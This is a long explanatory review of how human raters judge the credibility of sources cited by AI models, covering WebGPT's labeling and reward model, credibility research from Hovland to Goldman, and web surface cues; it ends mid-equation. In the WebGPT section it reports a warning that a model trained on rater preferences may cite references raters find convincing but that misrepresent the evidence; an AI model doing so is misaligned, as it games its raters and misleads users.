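# How well human raters can judge the credibility of sources cited by AI models

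## What raters are asked to judge when an answer cites sources

A rater is a person, paid or unpaid, who scores a language model's answers for an AI developer or researcher. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of their answers now cite sources, which are the pages, papers or documents that the answers link to or quote as evidence. A rater who takes the evidence seriously has to judge whether each source is credible. Psychologists, education researchers and communication researchers have studied for decades how ordinary readers make this judgment, and raters are a newer case of the same problem.

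In the simplest version of the task, raters compare two responses. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2023) told raters to read a prompt and two chatbot responses, then mark on a slider from 1 to 8 which response was more helpful. He defined helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The slider had no midpoint, so raters who found the responses equally helpful still had to favor one slightly by choosing 4 or 5.

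Developers use ratings like these to evaluate which of two models does better and to train a model to behave differently. A rater's mistake does more damage in training, because the model learns to produce more of whatever raters preferred, including what they preferred by mistake.

### From a preference to a trained model

WebGPT is an early example of a model whose cited answers were judged by human raters. OpenAI built it in 2021 by training GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to search the web and answer questions with references. The model is long obsolete, but the paper about it describes the raters' work step by step.

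In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions using a simple text browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons. In each, a contractor (a "labeler" in the paper) read two answers to the same question, each with its own references, and chose the better one or called a tie. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

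People can't score every answer that a model might produce, so the comparisons went into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human preferences. It takes in a question and an answer with its references, and outputs a single number $r$. The gap between two such numbers gives the predicted chance that a labeler will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

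When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible, with a tie counting as half a win for each answer. The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

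From then on, the reward model scores answers in place of the rater. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the answering model to produce higher-scoring answers. Labelers preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The reward model learns only from labelers' preferences. If labelers tend to favor answers whose sources have official-sounding names, the model can learn to score those answers highly, and nothing in the data marks this as an error.

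### Why the answers carried references

When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it said it required citations because language models sometimes produce false but plausible statements, which a labeler reading a fluent paragraph on an unfamiliar subject cannot quickly spot. Claims can be "technical, subjective or vague", but with a citation the labeler can check whether a reliable source supports the claim, which is easier. Nakano and colleagues also expected less noise, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for comparing a claim with a passage than for deciding whether the claim is true.

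When the model quoted an extract from a page while browsing, the system stored the page's title, its domain name and the extract as a reference. Labelers could see these references when they judged the answer. The team did not require them to do their own research, because that "would have been difficult and subjective".

In a side experiment comparing WebGPT's answers with the top-voted answers on Reddit, the team removed all references, hired new contractors, and told them to use a search engine to fact-check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. These contractors had to consult the wider web, whereas raters who saw references could rely on extracts the model had selected.

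### What WebGPT's labelers had to do

The comparison procedure had seven steps. The labeler

1. read the question, and flagged it if it made no sense or should not have an answer;
2. read the first answer and its references;
3. rated the trustworthiness of the references;
4. marked each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance;
5. did the same for the second answer;
6. compared the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence;
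7. gave a final rating for overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

The procedure printed in the paper has one line on trustworthiness, "Rate the trustworthiness of any references relied upon by the answer," and gives no criteria or scale for it. Contractors also received a video and a longer instruction document.

Labelers used their judgment for the final rating, but they had a rough order of priorities. Unsupported information came first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question at all. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or if a *reliable* reference backed it. A labeler who distrusted a source should therefore have treated the claims resting on it as unsupported and marked the answer down.

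This was the only way a source's trustworthiness could influence the model through the comparisons, and it was limited. For most of the project, every step except the final rating was optional in 90% of comparisons. When labelers did rate trustworthiness, the team didn't use those ratings in training. They used only the final preference, and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

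The labeling was reasonably careful by the standards of the field. The 56 contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree, went through a paid trial, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper gives no separate agreement rate for judgments of source trustworthiness, so it is hard to say whether the labelers shared a standard for it.

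### Truth, support, reliability and credibility

WebGPT's definition of "supported" combines two judgments, and the final rating combines several more. To see them separately, suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The model answers "up to ten days" and links to the website of the Home Food Safety Institute, an organization invented for this example.

The claim is false, because ten days is far too long. To judge whether it is true, a rater has to know something about food safety or look it up elsewhere.

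Raters are asked whether the source *supports* the claim, meaning that it contains the information the answer attributes to it. Here it does, because the page has a table of storage times that lists ten days for rice. A rater can settle this by reading the page. If the table had listed two days, the answer would have failed on support, no matter how good the page was.

A source's *reliability* is how often its statements are true, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Suppose that a maker of plastic food boxes runs the Institute, and that half the storage times in the table are wrong. The rater can't see either fact on the page. The quickest way to find out who runs the Institute would be to leave the site and search for the Institute's name, which is known as lateral reading. WebGPT's raters were not asked to do this.

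Raters may be asked whether a source seems credible, meaning how believable it seems to them. A sober name, a clean layout and a list of references can be enough for a rater to believe a source. *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) explains that researchers in communication and psychology treat credibility as a perception in the receiver, not an objective property of the source. Two people can therefore find the same page credible to different degrees, though the accuracy of its information does not depend on either of them.

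Almost any combination of these answers is possible. A source's overall reliability doesn't determine whether it is right about rice. But confirming that a source supports a claim is stronger evidence that the claim is true when the source is more reliable. A storage time picked at random from the Institute's table has a 50% chance of being true, no matter how faithfully the model copied it. For the same sort of claim from a site where 95% of the entries are right, the chance is 95%. A rater who confirms support has confirmed only that the model copied correctly, and needs some estimate of the source's reliability to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

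The rater who believed the Institute made a false acceptance, which means judging an unreliable source credible. The opposite error, a false rejection, is judging a reliable source not credible. For example, a retired food microbiologist might publish entirely correct storage times on a homemade page full of advertisements. A rater who marks down an answer for citing that page makes a false rejection.

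False acceptances reward a model for citing bad pages, and false rejections train it to avoid good ones, probably starting with the obscure and specialized ones. A rater can avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every source, or all false rejections by accepting every source, without any skill at telling good sources from bad. The rate at which people accept bad sources is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which they reject good ones.

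### The wish-making answer

Nakano and colleagues on the WebGPT team list how to rate the trustworthiness of sources among the "difficult judgment calls" they made, and did not expect everyone to agree with their choices. OpenAI asked "What makes a source reliable?" and conceded that the model had probably not picked up much of the nuance. In both texts, the team calls for research across disciplines to find better criteria. They also warn in both that a model that needs to persuade raters may pick references the raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence.

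The WebGPT team tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. One question is whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT's answer began by saying that a person can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". The paper presents this as an example of the model quoting from an unreliable source. GPT-3, without a browser, gave a better answer, "I have no comment", which the test counts as truthful though uninformative.

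This is one example, which the authors say they picked to illustrate a failure. Overall, WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true. They suspect the model failed because it had learned from everyday questions on the Reddit forum, while TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately adversarial. They suggest training on adversarial questions, but paying close attention to how labelers judge the trustworthiness of sources. That advice seems right to me, based on logic rather than data, because a labeler who accepts the page about wishes would be teaching the model to cite it.

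### Instructions from 2025 and 2026

More recent instructions mostly concern "deep research" systems, which search many pages and write a long report with citations. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, print the full guidelines they gave to 16 raters, all with at least a master's degree. The raters read two reports on the same question, spent 10 to 15 minutes on the pair, and had to choose the one they preferred. They considered whether each report met the information need and how useful, complete and coherent it was. They were also told not to be impressed by the number of citations, and to check whether each citation was relevant and supported the claim next to it.

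None of the four criteria is the reliability of the cited sources. A rater could still let a dubious source influence the choice, perhaps under usefulness, where verifiable citations count in a report's favor, but the guidelines don't call for it. Two raters agreed on 71.4% of pairs, close to the WebGPT figure. The preferences were again used in training, but less directly. They were used to train one model to write grading criteria for each question. A second model scored reports against those criteria, and the scores served as rewards for the system that writes the reports.

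Other instructions deliberately limit raters to judging whether the evidence supports a claim. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), which deals with claims worded more strongly than their evidence allows, annotators use only the passage on the screen and ignore outside knowledge about whether the claim is true. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare a report's sentences with notes written by the system's own subagents, and the guidelines say "there is no need to open external URLs". These are sensible ways to isolate one kind of mistake, but a sentence that passes such a check may still rely on an unreliable source.

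*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, assesses the trustworthiness of a cited source's domain separately from whether the source supports the claim. Two evaluators marked 100 claims as supported or not supported by the cited source.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in grading the sources themselves. Two graduate students scored 45 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight scales, and the team used those scores to calibrate an AI grader, which then scored nearly 4,000 pages. The scales cover relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, author accountability, owner accountability, domain reputation, and layout clarity. The stated aim is to give higher scores to the sources users are most likely to appreciate and read, which is closer to credibility than to reliability, although factual accuracy is one of the scales. If the eight scores were simply averaged,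 a page with the lowest mark for factual accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 4.5 out of 5.

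## Expertise and trustworthiness, the two parts of credibility

A source can mislead readers because its author doesn't know the truth or chooses not to tell it. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale made this distinction in the early 1950s. They argued that people find a source credible when they think its author has *expertise*, meaning the author is in a position to know the truth, and *trustworthiness*, meaning the author is willing to tell it. The instruction for WebGPT's labelers to rate "trustworthiness" didn't distinguish ignorant authors from dishonest ones.

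The two kinds of failure leave a reader in different positions. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) compared expertise to the slope of a regression line and bias to its intercept. One of their examples is a used-car salesman, who may know exactly what his cars are worth but gains if buyers think they are worth more. Suppose the cars on a lot are worth $m$ on average, and one of them is worth $v$. A source's estimate for that car is then roughly

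$$\text{estimate} = m + a + b\,(v - m)$$

where $a$ is the source's bias and $b$ is how closely its estimates follow the real values. Take three cars worth \$4,000, \$6,000 and \$8,000. A salesman with perfect knowledge who adds \$1,000 to everything ($a = 1000$, $b = 1$) quotes \$5,000, \$7,000 and \$9,000. An honest friend who knows only what an average car costs ($a = 0$, $b = 0$) says \$6,000 each time. The friend is right on average and no help in choosing a car. The salesman is more useful, provided that the buyer knows about the extra \$1,000 and subtracts it.

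### An industry scientist and an honest amateur

A scientist who works for a drug company resembles the salesman, but readers often want a yes or a no from her, and they can't subtract \$1,000 from "this drug is worth its price". They can instead ask how often someone in her position would say otherwise. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader therefore learns little when a company's study doesn't criticize the drug, and much more when it does. The gap doesn't show how much distortion there was, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

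A drug company's scientist may be an excellent source on how its drug is absorbed in the gut, if the company gains nothing from one answer over another. Her trustworthiness depends on the question, so a rater who rejects everything from a company's website will reject some credible sources.

A source can be trustworthy but lack expertise. A beekeeper might write a detailed blog post about what killed her hives, selling nothing and describing her own mistakes. She is a good source on when the bees died and what the hives looked like. But she would have needed a laboratory to identify the virus that killed them, and her candor is no evidence that she had one. A reader who accepts her diagnosis because she seems honest is treating trustworthiness as evidence of expertise.

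### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how the name of an article's source affects readers when the text stays the same. They wrote articles on four controversies: whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close movie theaters. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either version could carry a trusted or a distrusted name. For the submarine article, the names were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

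The readers were Yale students in a history course. They filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how trustworthy they found a long list of sources. About 94% called Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*. Five days later, Hovland came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets. Each booklet had four articles, two attributed to trusted sources and two to distrusted ones, with the source named at the end of each article. The students answered questions about the facts and their own opinions right after reading, and again without warning four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 article readings to analyze.

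The source's name barely affected what the students learned. They answered 84.0% of the factual questions correctly when the source was trusted and 81.5% when it was distrusted. But the name had a large effect on their opinions. The share of cases in which opinions shifted toward the article's position, minus the share in which they shifted away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap was widest for the submarine article, at 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The effect was slightly reversed for the article on movie theaters, where a gossip columnist moved more students than *Fortune* magazine did.

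Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, which left net shifts of about 12% and 14% respectively.

The sample was small, with 61 students from one class, and the experiment can't separate expertise from trustworthiness because the students rated only how "trustworthy" each source was. They presumably doubted *Pravda*'s honesty and the gossip columnist's knowledge of the movie business, but both sources counted as "low credibility" in the analysis. *When Do Sources Persuade?* (2022) raises a broader objection to experiments of this type, which usually contrast famous or stereotypical sources. Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differ in nationality, politics and much else, so it is often unclear whether credibility or some other characteristic persuaded people.

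Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) and concluded that highly credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, though high credibility is a liability under certain conditions. The typical effect is moderate at best. In the meta-analysis *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, changing the source accounted for nine percent of explained variance on average, a figure that is probably too high because it covers only studies with significant findings.

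### When readers lean on the source

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* describes when people go by the source and when they go by the arguments. On the central route to persuasion, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments seem good. They take this route when they have both the ability and the motivation to think about the issue. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and use something easier, such as the speaker's reputation. Collins and colleagues (2018) summarize a 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues in which the source was either a Princeton professor or a local high school class. Persuasion depended on the source's reliability when the issue mattered little to participants personally, and on the strength of the arguments when it mattered to them.

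The *heuristic-systematic model*, which Chaiken (1980) set out in an early form, gives a similar role to simple rules such as "experts are usually right." Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, explain that people in this model think only as much as they need to feel confident. If the rule makes them confident enough, they stop. If they want more confidence and are able to get it, they also examine the arguments, and both can then affect the verdict. Petty and Cacioppo originally described more of a trade-off between the two kinds of thinking, but Petty later accepted that they can occur together.

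Collins and colleagues list several ways a source can influence even people who think carefully. The source can be evidence in its own right, as when a good-looking person recommends a beauty product. It can also bias their thinking. If they learn that the source is credible after reading an argument, they can become more confident in whatever they already thought.

Both models suggest that raters will rely on the source most when an answer is technical and they can't follow its reasoning. Paying them more or telling them to be careful makes them more motivated but no more able to follow the reasoning. Relying on the source is sensible when they can't follow it, as long as their impression of the source is accurate.

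### The sleeper effect

Hovland had seen opinions shift late once before, during the Second World War, when he and his colleagues showed American soldiers an Army propaganda film. The film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days, and they named this delayed increase the *sleeper effect*. They first suggested that the soldiers discounted the film because they distrusted whoever had made it, then forgot who that was but remembered what the film said.

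The Yale data didn't fit this very well. Among students who had not already agreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it right after reading and 55% could still name it four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people only have to stop thinking of the source when the subject comes up, not forget it. A student might answer a question about submarines without *Pravda* coming to mind, yet name *Pravda* at once if asked who wrote the article. If this explanation, which later researchers call *dissociation*, is right, a reminder of the source should undo the effect. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. In Kumkale and Albarracín's recalculation, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who got the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who didn't. That is the predicted pattern, but neither change is clearly different from zero.

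Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, reviewed the evidence and found the effect only under restrictive experimental conditions, in subgroups with particular personalities. Gillig and Greenwald were similarly skeptical a year later. Part of the dispute was over what counts as a sleeper effect. In a relative sleeper effect, a trusted source loses influence while a distrusted one stays level, so the gap between them closes even though agreement with the distrusted source hasn't risen. An absolute sleeper effect requires that agreement to rise, and by more than it does among people who never saw the message.

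In 17 experiments in the 1980s, Pratkanis and colleagues found that the sleeper effect mostly appeared when people got the reason for doubt after the message. They suggested that the two cancel out at first, but that what people hear first tends to influence them for longer, so the doubt fades before the message does.

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. The typical group that received a warning had only 27 people, too few to detect a small effect, which helps explain the failed replications. The figures below are changes in agreement between the immediate and the delayed test, in standard deviations.

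| Condition | Change over time | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Credible source, or another reason to accept | −0.21 | 47 |
| Any reason to doubt | +0.08 | 72 |
| No message at all | +0.08 | 13 |
| Reason to doubt is a note disowning the message | +0.22 | 15 |
| Reason to doubt is a noncredible source | +0.02 | 45 |
| Noncredible source, named after the message | +0.09 | 9 |

On average, then, the effect was only relative. People who had a reason to doubt the message changed their views no more than people who had never seen the message. An absolute effect of about 0.25 appeared when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message. The researchers inferred this ability and motivation from repeated messages, personal relevance and prior knowledge. The effect was also larger where fewer people remembered the reason for doubt.

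The figures of 0.02 and 0.09 matter most for someone reading a bad source, but the uncertainty range for each includes zero. The evidence for a delayed rise comes mainly from cases where a note told people that the message was false. The evidence that a good source's advantage fades is stronger.

In a later experiment, Albarracín and colleagues (2017) found a different kind of sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible sources gained influence over time. The equivalent in an AI model's answer would be a weak argument with a link to a famous journal.

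Raters often see the source after the claim, because the link usually comes at the end of the sentence, and they have a reason to think about what they read. Both conditions favor a delayed change in belief, but raters record their scores within minutes, before any such change could take place. The effect would matter more for a rater who correctly rejects a page, then sees the same claim in another answer weeks later and can't recall what was wrong with the page.

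### How a novice can tell which expert to trust

While persuasion researchers study whom people believe, Goldman asks whom they would be *justified* in believing. He imagines a novice facing two experts who contradict each other on a subject where the novice has no opinion worth relying on. A rater comparing two answers with conflicting claims and different sources is in much the same position.

Goldman defines an expert by the truth. An expert holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, or far fewer false ones, and has the skill to answer new questions about it. Someone whom people widely take for an expert has only a reputation for expertise, which may be undeserved. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

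- the arguments that each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the two by experts on expertise, including credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Novices find it hard to judge experts' arguments directly, because the premises are often technical claims that novices can't check. Goldman thinks the arguments can still help indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. But the novice has to see the two argue, and a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is.

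Agreement from other experts is worth less than it seems unless they formed their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two experts believe it. The weight of their joint agreement is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

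Suppose each of two experts would believe a claim $H$ 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% confident in $H$ after hearing that one of them believes it. If the second expert reached the same view independently, that agreement is also four times as likely if $H$ is true as if it is false, and the novice's confidence should rise to about 94%. If the second expert simply repeats whatever the first one says, confidence should stay at 80%, however many others did the same. Similarly, five links to news sites that all copied one press release provide no more evidence than one of those links.

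Credentials have this problem too. They show that established members of a field were satisfied with a newcomer, and the whole field may share a bias. Evidence about the experts' interests is often the easiest for a novice to get, but it helps only when one expert is more compromised than the other.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can use to judge an expert. He argues that a novice can check one without already knowing the right answers, because some answers become easy to check with time. For example, few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something special. The novice can then extend some trust to the people whom this expert trained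 or recommends.

### Objections to Goldman's account

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can accept both. Burge's principle is more relevant to a rater who has only one page and no competing source, but even then, evidence about the source can cancel the entitlement. Goldman gives the example of a man who confidently describes passing cars but turns out to be blindfolded.

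Goldman's argument about numbers has drawn more specific criticism. John Pollock suggested that novices may treat experts as independent, and so go by how many agree, until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman answered that people in one field so often take their views from the same few colleagues that independence is a poor default. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he holds that experts who follow others can sometimes add weight, and he thinks Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A doctor who repeats a colleague's diagnosis without examining the patient adds no evidence about the illness, but if she chose that colleague from among fifty, her choice is some evidence that he is good at his job. Goldman's formula leaves this out because it treats the first expert's reliability as already known.

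*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects the approach of settling expert disputes by assessing the experts, arguing that it won't reliably lead novices to better-justified judgments. Goldman concedes part of this. He offers no general procedure and notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past record, but he claims that novices can sometimes do better than blind trust.

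### What a cited page leaves to go on

A rater who reads only the cited page is worse off than Goldman's juror, who hears both sides. The page contains one side's arguments, and its author chose which objections to mention. The author may report that experts agree, but the rater can't tell from that how independent those experts are. The page may list degrees and awards, but the rater can't confirm them without looking elsewhere. It rarely includes a track record, unless it is old enough to contain predictions that have since come true or failed.

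Of the five, a source's interests are the most likely to be visible. A journal article may have a funding statement, and a shop's advice page is usually on the same site as the shop. A declared interest is a reason for caution, but a source with no declared interest may still have one.

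## Surface cues: names, domains, design and reference lists

A surface cue is a feature visible on the page, such as the site's name, the ending of its web address, its layout or its list of references. The Home Food Safety Institute, the invented organization with the wrong storage times for rice, looks credible on all of them. How badly these cues mislead raters depends on how much people rely on them and how well they predict a site's accuracy. The best-known studies measured only how much people rely on them.

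### What people notice on a website

*How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002) describes a summer 2002 study in which 2,684 people each visited two live websites of the same kind, such as two health sites or two finance sites, and said which was more credible. The sites came from a pool of 100 in ten categories. Participants could also explain their choice, and the researchers sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, with each comment able to count under several.

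| Topic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| The company's motive | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name recognition and reputation | 14.1% |
| Who runs the site | 8.8% |
| Privacy policy | under 1% |

Fogg and colleagues found that people mentioned design most often when judging finance sites, in 54.6% of comments, and less often for news sites, in 39.6%. They suggest that people couldn't judge the accuracy of financial information and relied on appearance, motive and reputation instead. One man admitted that it was superficial, but he first noticed that one site was "a soothing green (sort of like money)" and the other a "jarring purple". In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts looked at the same sites in their own fields and cared much less about appearance.

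The 46.1% is a share of comments, though the study's summary also presents it as a share of people. The participants were mostly supporters of charities that received \$5 for each completed session, so they don't represent all web users. Comments also record what people chose to mention, which may not be what determined their judgment. For example, someone who picks a site because they know its name may still write about its colors.

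The researchers didn't check whether the sites were accurate, but the participants seem to have chosen better than their comments suggest. Among the ten health sites, the Mayo Clinic's site won 77% of its comparisons and the National Institutes of Health's won more than 70%, placing both in the top three.

Fogg's *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* proposes that a cue affects a person's judgment only if they notice it and then interpret it as good or bad. In a telephone poll in early 2002, people called privacy policies vital to a site's credibility, but Fogg's participants almost never mentioned these policies when they visited real sites. The poll asked people to interpret a cue that they would not have noticed on their own.

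Fogg uses the same idea to explain a student's 1999 experiment, in which typing errors hurt a page's credibility more when readers had a greater need for the information. Readers with more at stake look harder and so notice more errors. Raters told to be careful may also look harder, but they could notice typos when they should be noticing the publisher's name. Fogg concedes that the theory may seem like common sense, and it fits these results partly because Fogg already had them when devising it.

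People also bring rules of thumb to a page. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, drew on focus groups with 109 participants and found that most relied on other people to judge credibility. They identified six rules, which Metzger and Flanagin later explained:

- *reputation*: prefer a source whose name you recognize;
- *endorsement*: believe a source that other people believe;
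- *consistency*: believe information once an independent source agrees with it;
- *self-confirmation*: believe what fits your existing views;
- *expectancy violation*: distrust a site that does something unexpected, such as asking for too much personal information or misspelling words;
- *persuasive intent*: distrust a site that seems to be selling something.

A rater can apply the reputation, expectancy violation and persuasive intent rules without leaving the page. The consistency rule takes more work because it requires a second source. Under the self-confirmation rule, raters rely on what they already believe, so a rater who already thinks that rice keeps for ten days will find the Institute credible whatever its page looks like.

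### Tests in which the cues point the wrong way

Between January 2015 and June 2016, the Stanford History Education Group gave 56 tasks to students from middle school to university in 12 states. Its report, *Evaluating Information* (2016), is based on 7,804 responses. *The Challenge That's Bigger Than Fake News* (McGrew, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) describes more of the tasks. Five of them follow.

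| Task | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell news from advertising on the home page of *Slate*, an online magazine | 203 in middle school | More than 80% took an item labeled "sponsored content" for news |
| Judge a photo of misshapen daisies, posted as evidence of nuclear damage in Fukushima | 170 in high school | Fewer than 20% questioned where the post or photo came from |
| Choose the more reliable of a news story and an oil company's sponsored post, both on climate change | Over 200 in high school | Nearly 70% chose the oil company's post |
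| Decide whether to use an unknown commenter's health statistics in a research paper | 201 in middle school | More than 40% would use them |
| Decide whether minimumwage.com is a reliable source on minimum wage policy | 58 in college, 95 in advanced high school classes | 6% and 9% found out who was behind it |

The last task is closest to a rater's work. The article on minimumwage.com argued that higher pay for American fast-food workers would raise prices and unemployment. It linked to reports by the *New York Times* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*, and the site's "About" page said it was a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organization. The institute's own site looked even more polished. A public relations firm that also represents the restaurant industry runs the institute. Students were allowed to search the web and could have learned this by looking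 up the institute's name, but most never left the two sites. One student wrote that the institute's nonprofit status and "nonpartisan studies" made the source trustworthy.

The students wrongly thought they knew who was behind the site, but McGrew and colleagues point out that hidden backing doesn't make a site's information false.

A later study, *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021), used a better sample of 3,446 high school students, who matched the demographic profile of US high school students. They were given six tasks and a live internet connection. Two-thirds couldn't tell news from advertising on a popular home page. When the students investigated a site that claimed to "disseminate factual reports" on climate science, 96% never learned of its ties to the fossil fuel industry. They judged the site by its look, domain ending, "About" page and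 quantity of information.

The Stanford History Education Group found that more than half of students accepted an anonymous video filmed in Russia as "strong evidence" of voter fraud in the United States. Of the more than 3,000 students who responded, three traced the video to its source. Ninety percent of students got no credit on four of the six tasks.

These failure rates are very high, but the researchers deliberately chose material whose appearance misleads. The tests show how people judge bad sources that have good surface cues, but not how common such sources are on the web. They also provide little evidence about false rejections, although in the *Slate* task more than three-quarters of the students correctly identified the real news story and the ordinary advertisement.

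The *Slate* result counts against simply ignoring surface cues, because the words "sponsored content" are a very good one. Some students noticed the label but still called the item an article because they didn't know what it meant. In Fogg's terms, they failed at interpretation, not prominence.

### What a .org ending certifies

Many people treat the ending of a web address as a sign of credibility. Wineburg and Ziv (2020), in *We Must Teach Students to Recognize Misinformation*, quote a sophomore who said, "Reliable sources have .org at the end of the URL." They found the same idea in numerous college guides to the internet, which suggest that only nonprofits can have a .org address.

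Anyone can register a .org address. The Public Interest Registry, which runs the domain, calls it "open and unrestricted" in its *FAQs*. Wineburg and Ziv give the examples of Craigslist, a for-profit company, and Stormfront, a hate group. A .org ending therefore shows only that somebody registered the address. The registry's *PIR Policies* do reserve two of its other endings, .ngo and .ong, for nongovernmental organizations and their associations.

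Many .org sites belong to charities, so the ending may be a weak clue to who runs a site. But even knowing that a site belongs to a nonprofit wouldn't help a rater much in judging its credibility, since the Employment Policies Institute also described itself as a nonprofit.

Some domain endings are more informative because registration is restricted. Only US government bodies can register a .gov address, and .edu is largely limited to accredited American colleges and universities. But the ending shows who controls the address, not necessarily who wrote the page. PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, has a .gov address because the National Institutes of Health runs it. Its papers come from researchers around the world, and the government hasn't vouched for their conclusions.

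### How accurate a judgment from cues can be

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. People can't see a source's reliability directly, so they infer it from cues, some of which are more closely related to reliability than others. In the 1960s, researchers turned this *lens model* into an equation that separates the quality of the cues from the skill of the person using them.

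Imagine that a rater gives credibility scores to 100 cited pages, and that someone else then fact-checks every page to measure its actual reliability. The equation breaks down the correlation between the scores and the reliability:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$ is the rater's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the credibility scores and actual reliability. It is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
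- $R_e$ is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks actual reliability. It depends on the pages and not on the rater.
- $R_s$ is how closely a weighted sum of the same cues reproduces the rater's scores. It is high if the rater goes by the cues and applies them consistently.
- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the rater gives the cues the relative weights they deserve, and lower if, say, the rater makes too much of a .org ending.
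- $C$ is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the rater picks up something true about the pages that the weighted cues miss, for instance by looking up who publishes them.

Suppose that the cues predict reliability only modestly ($R_e = 0.4$), that the rater follows them closely ($R_s = 0.9$) with fairly sensible weights ($G = 0.8$), and that the rater knows nothing else about the pages ($C = 0$). The second half of the equation disappears, and

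$$r = 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \approx 0.29$$

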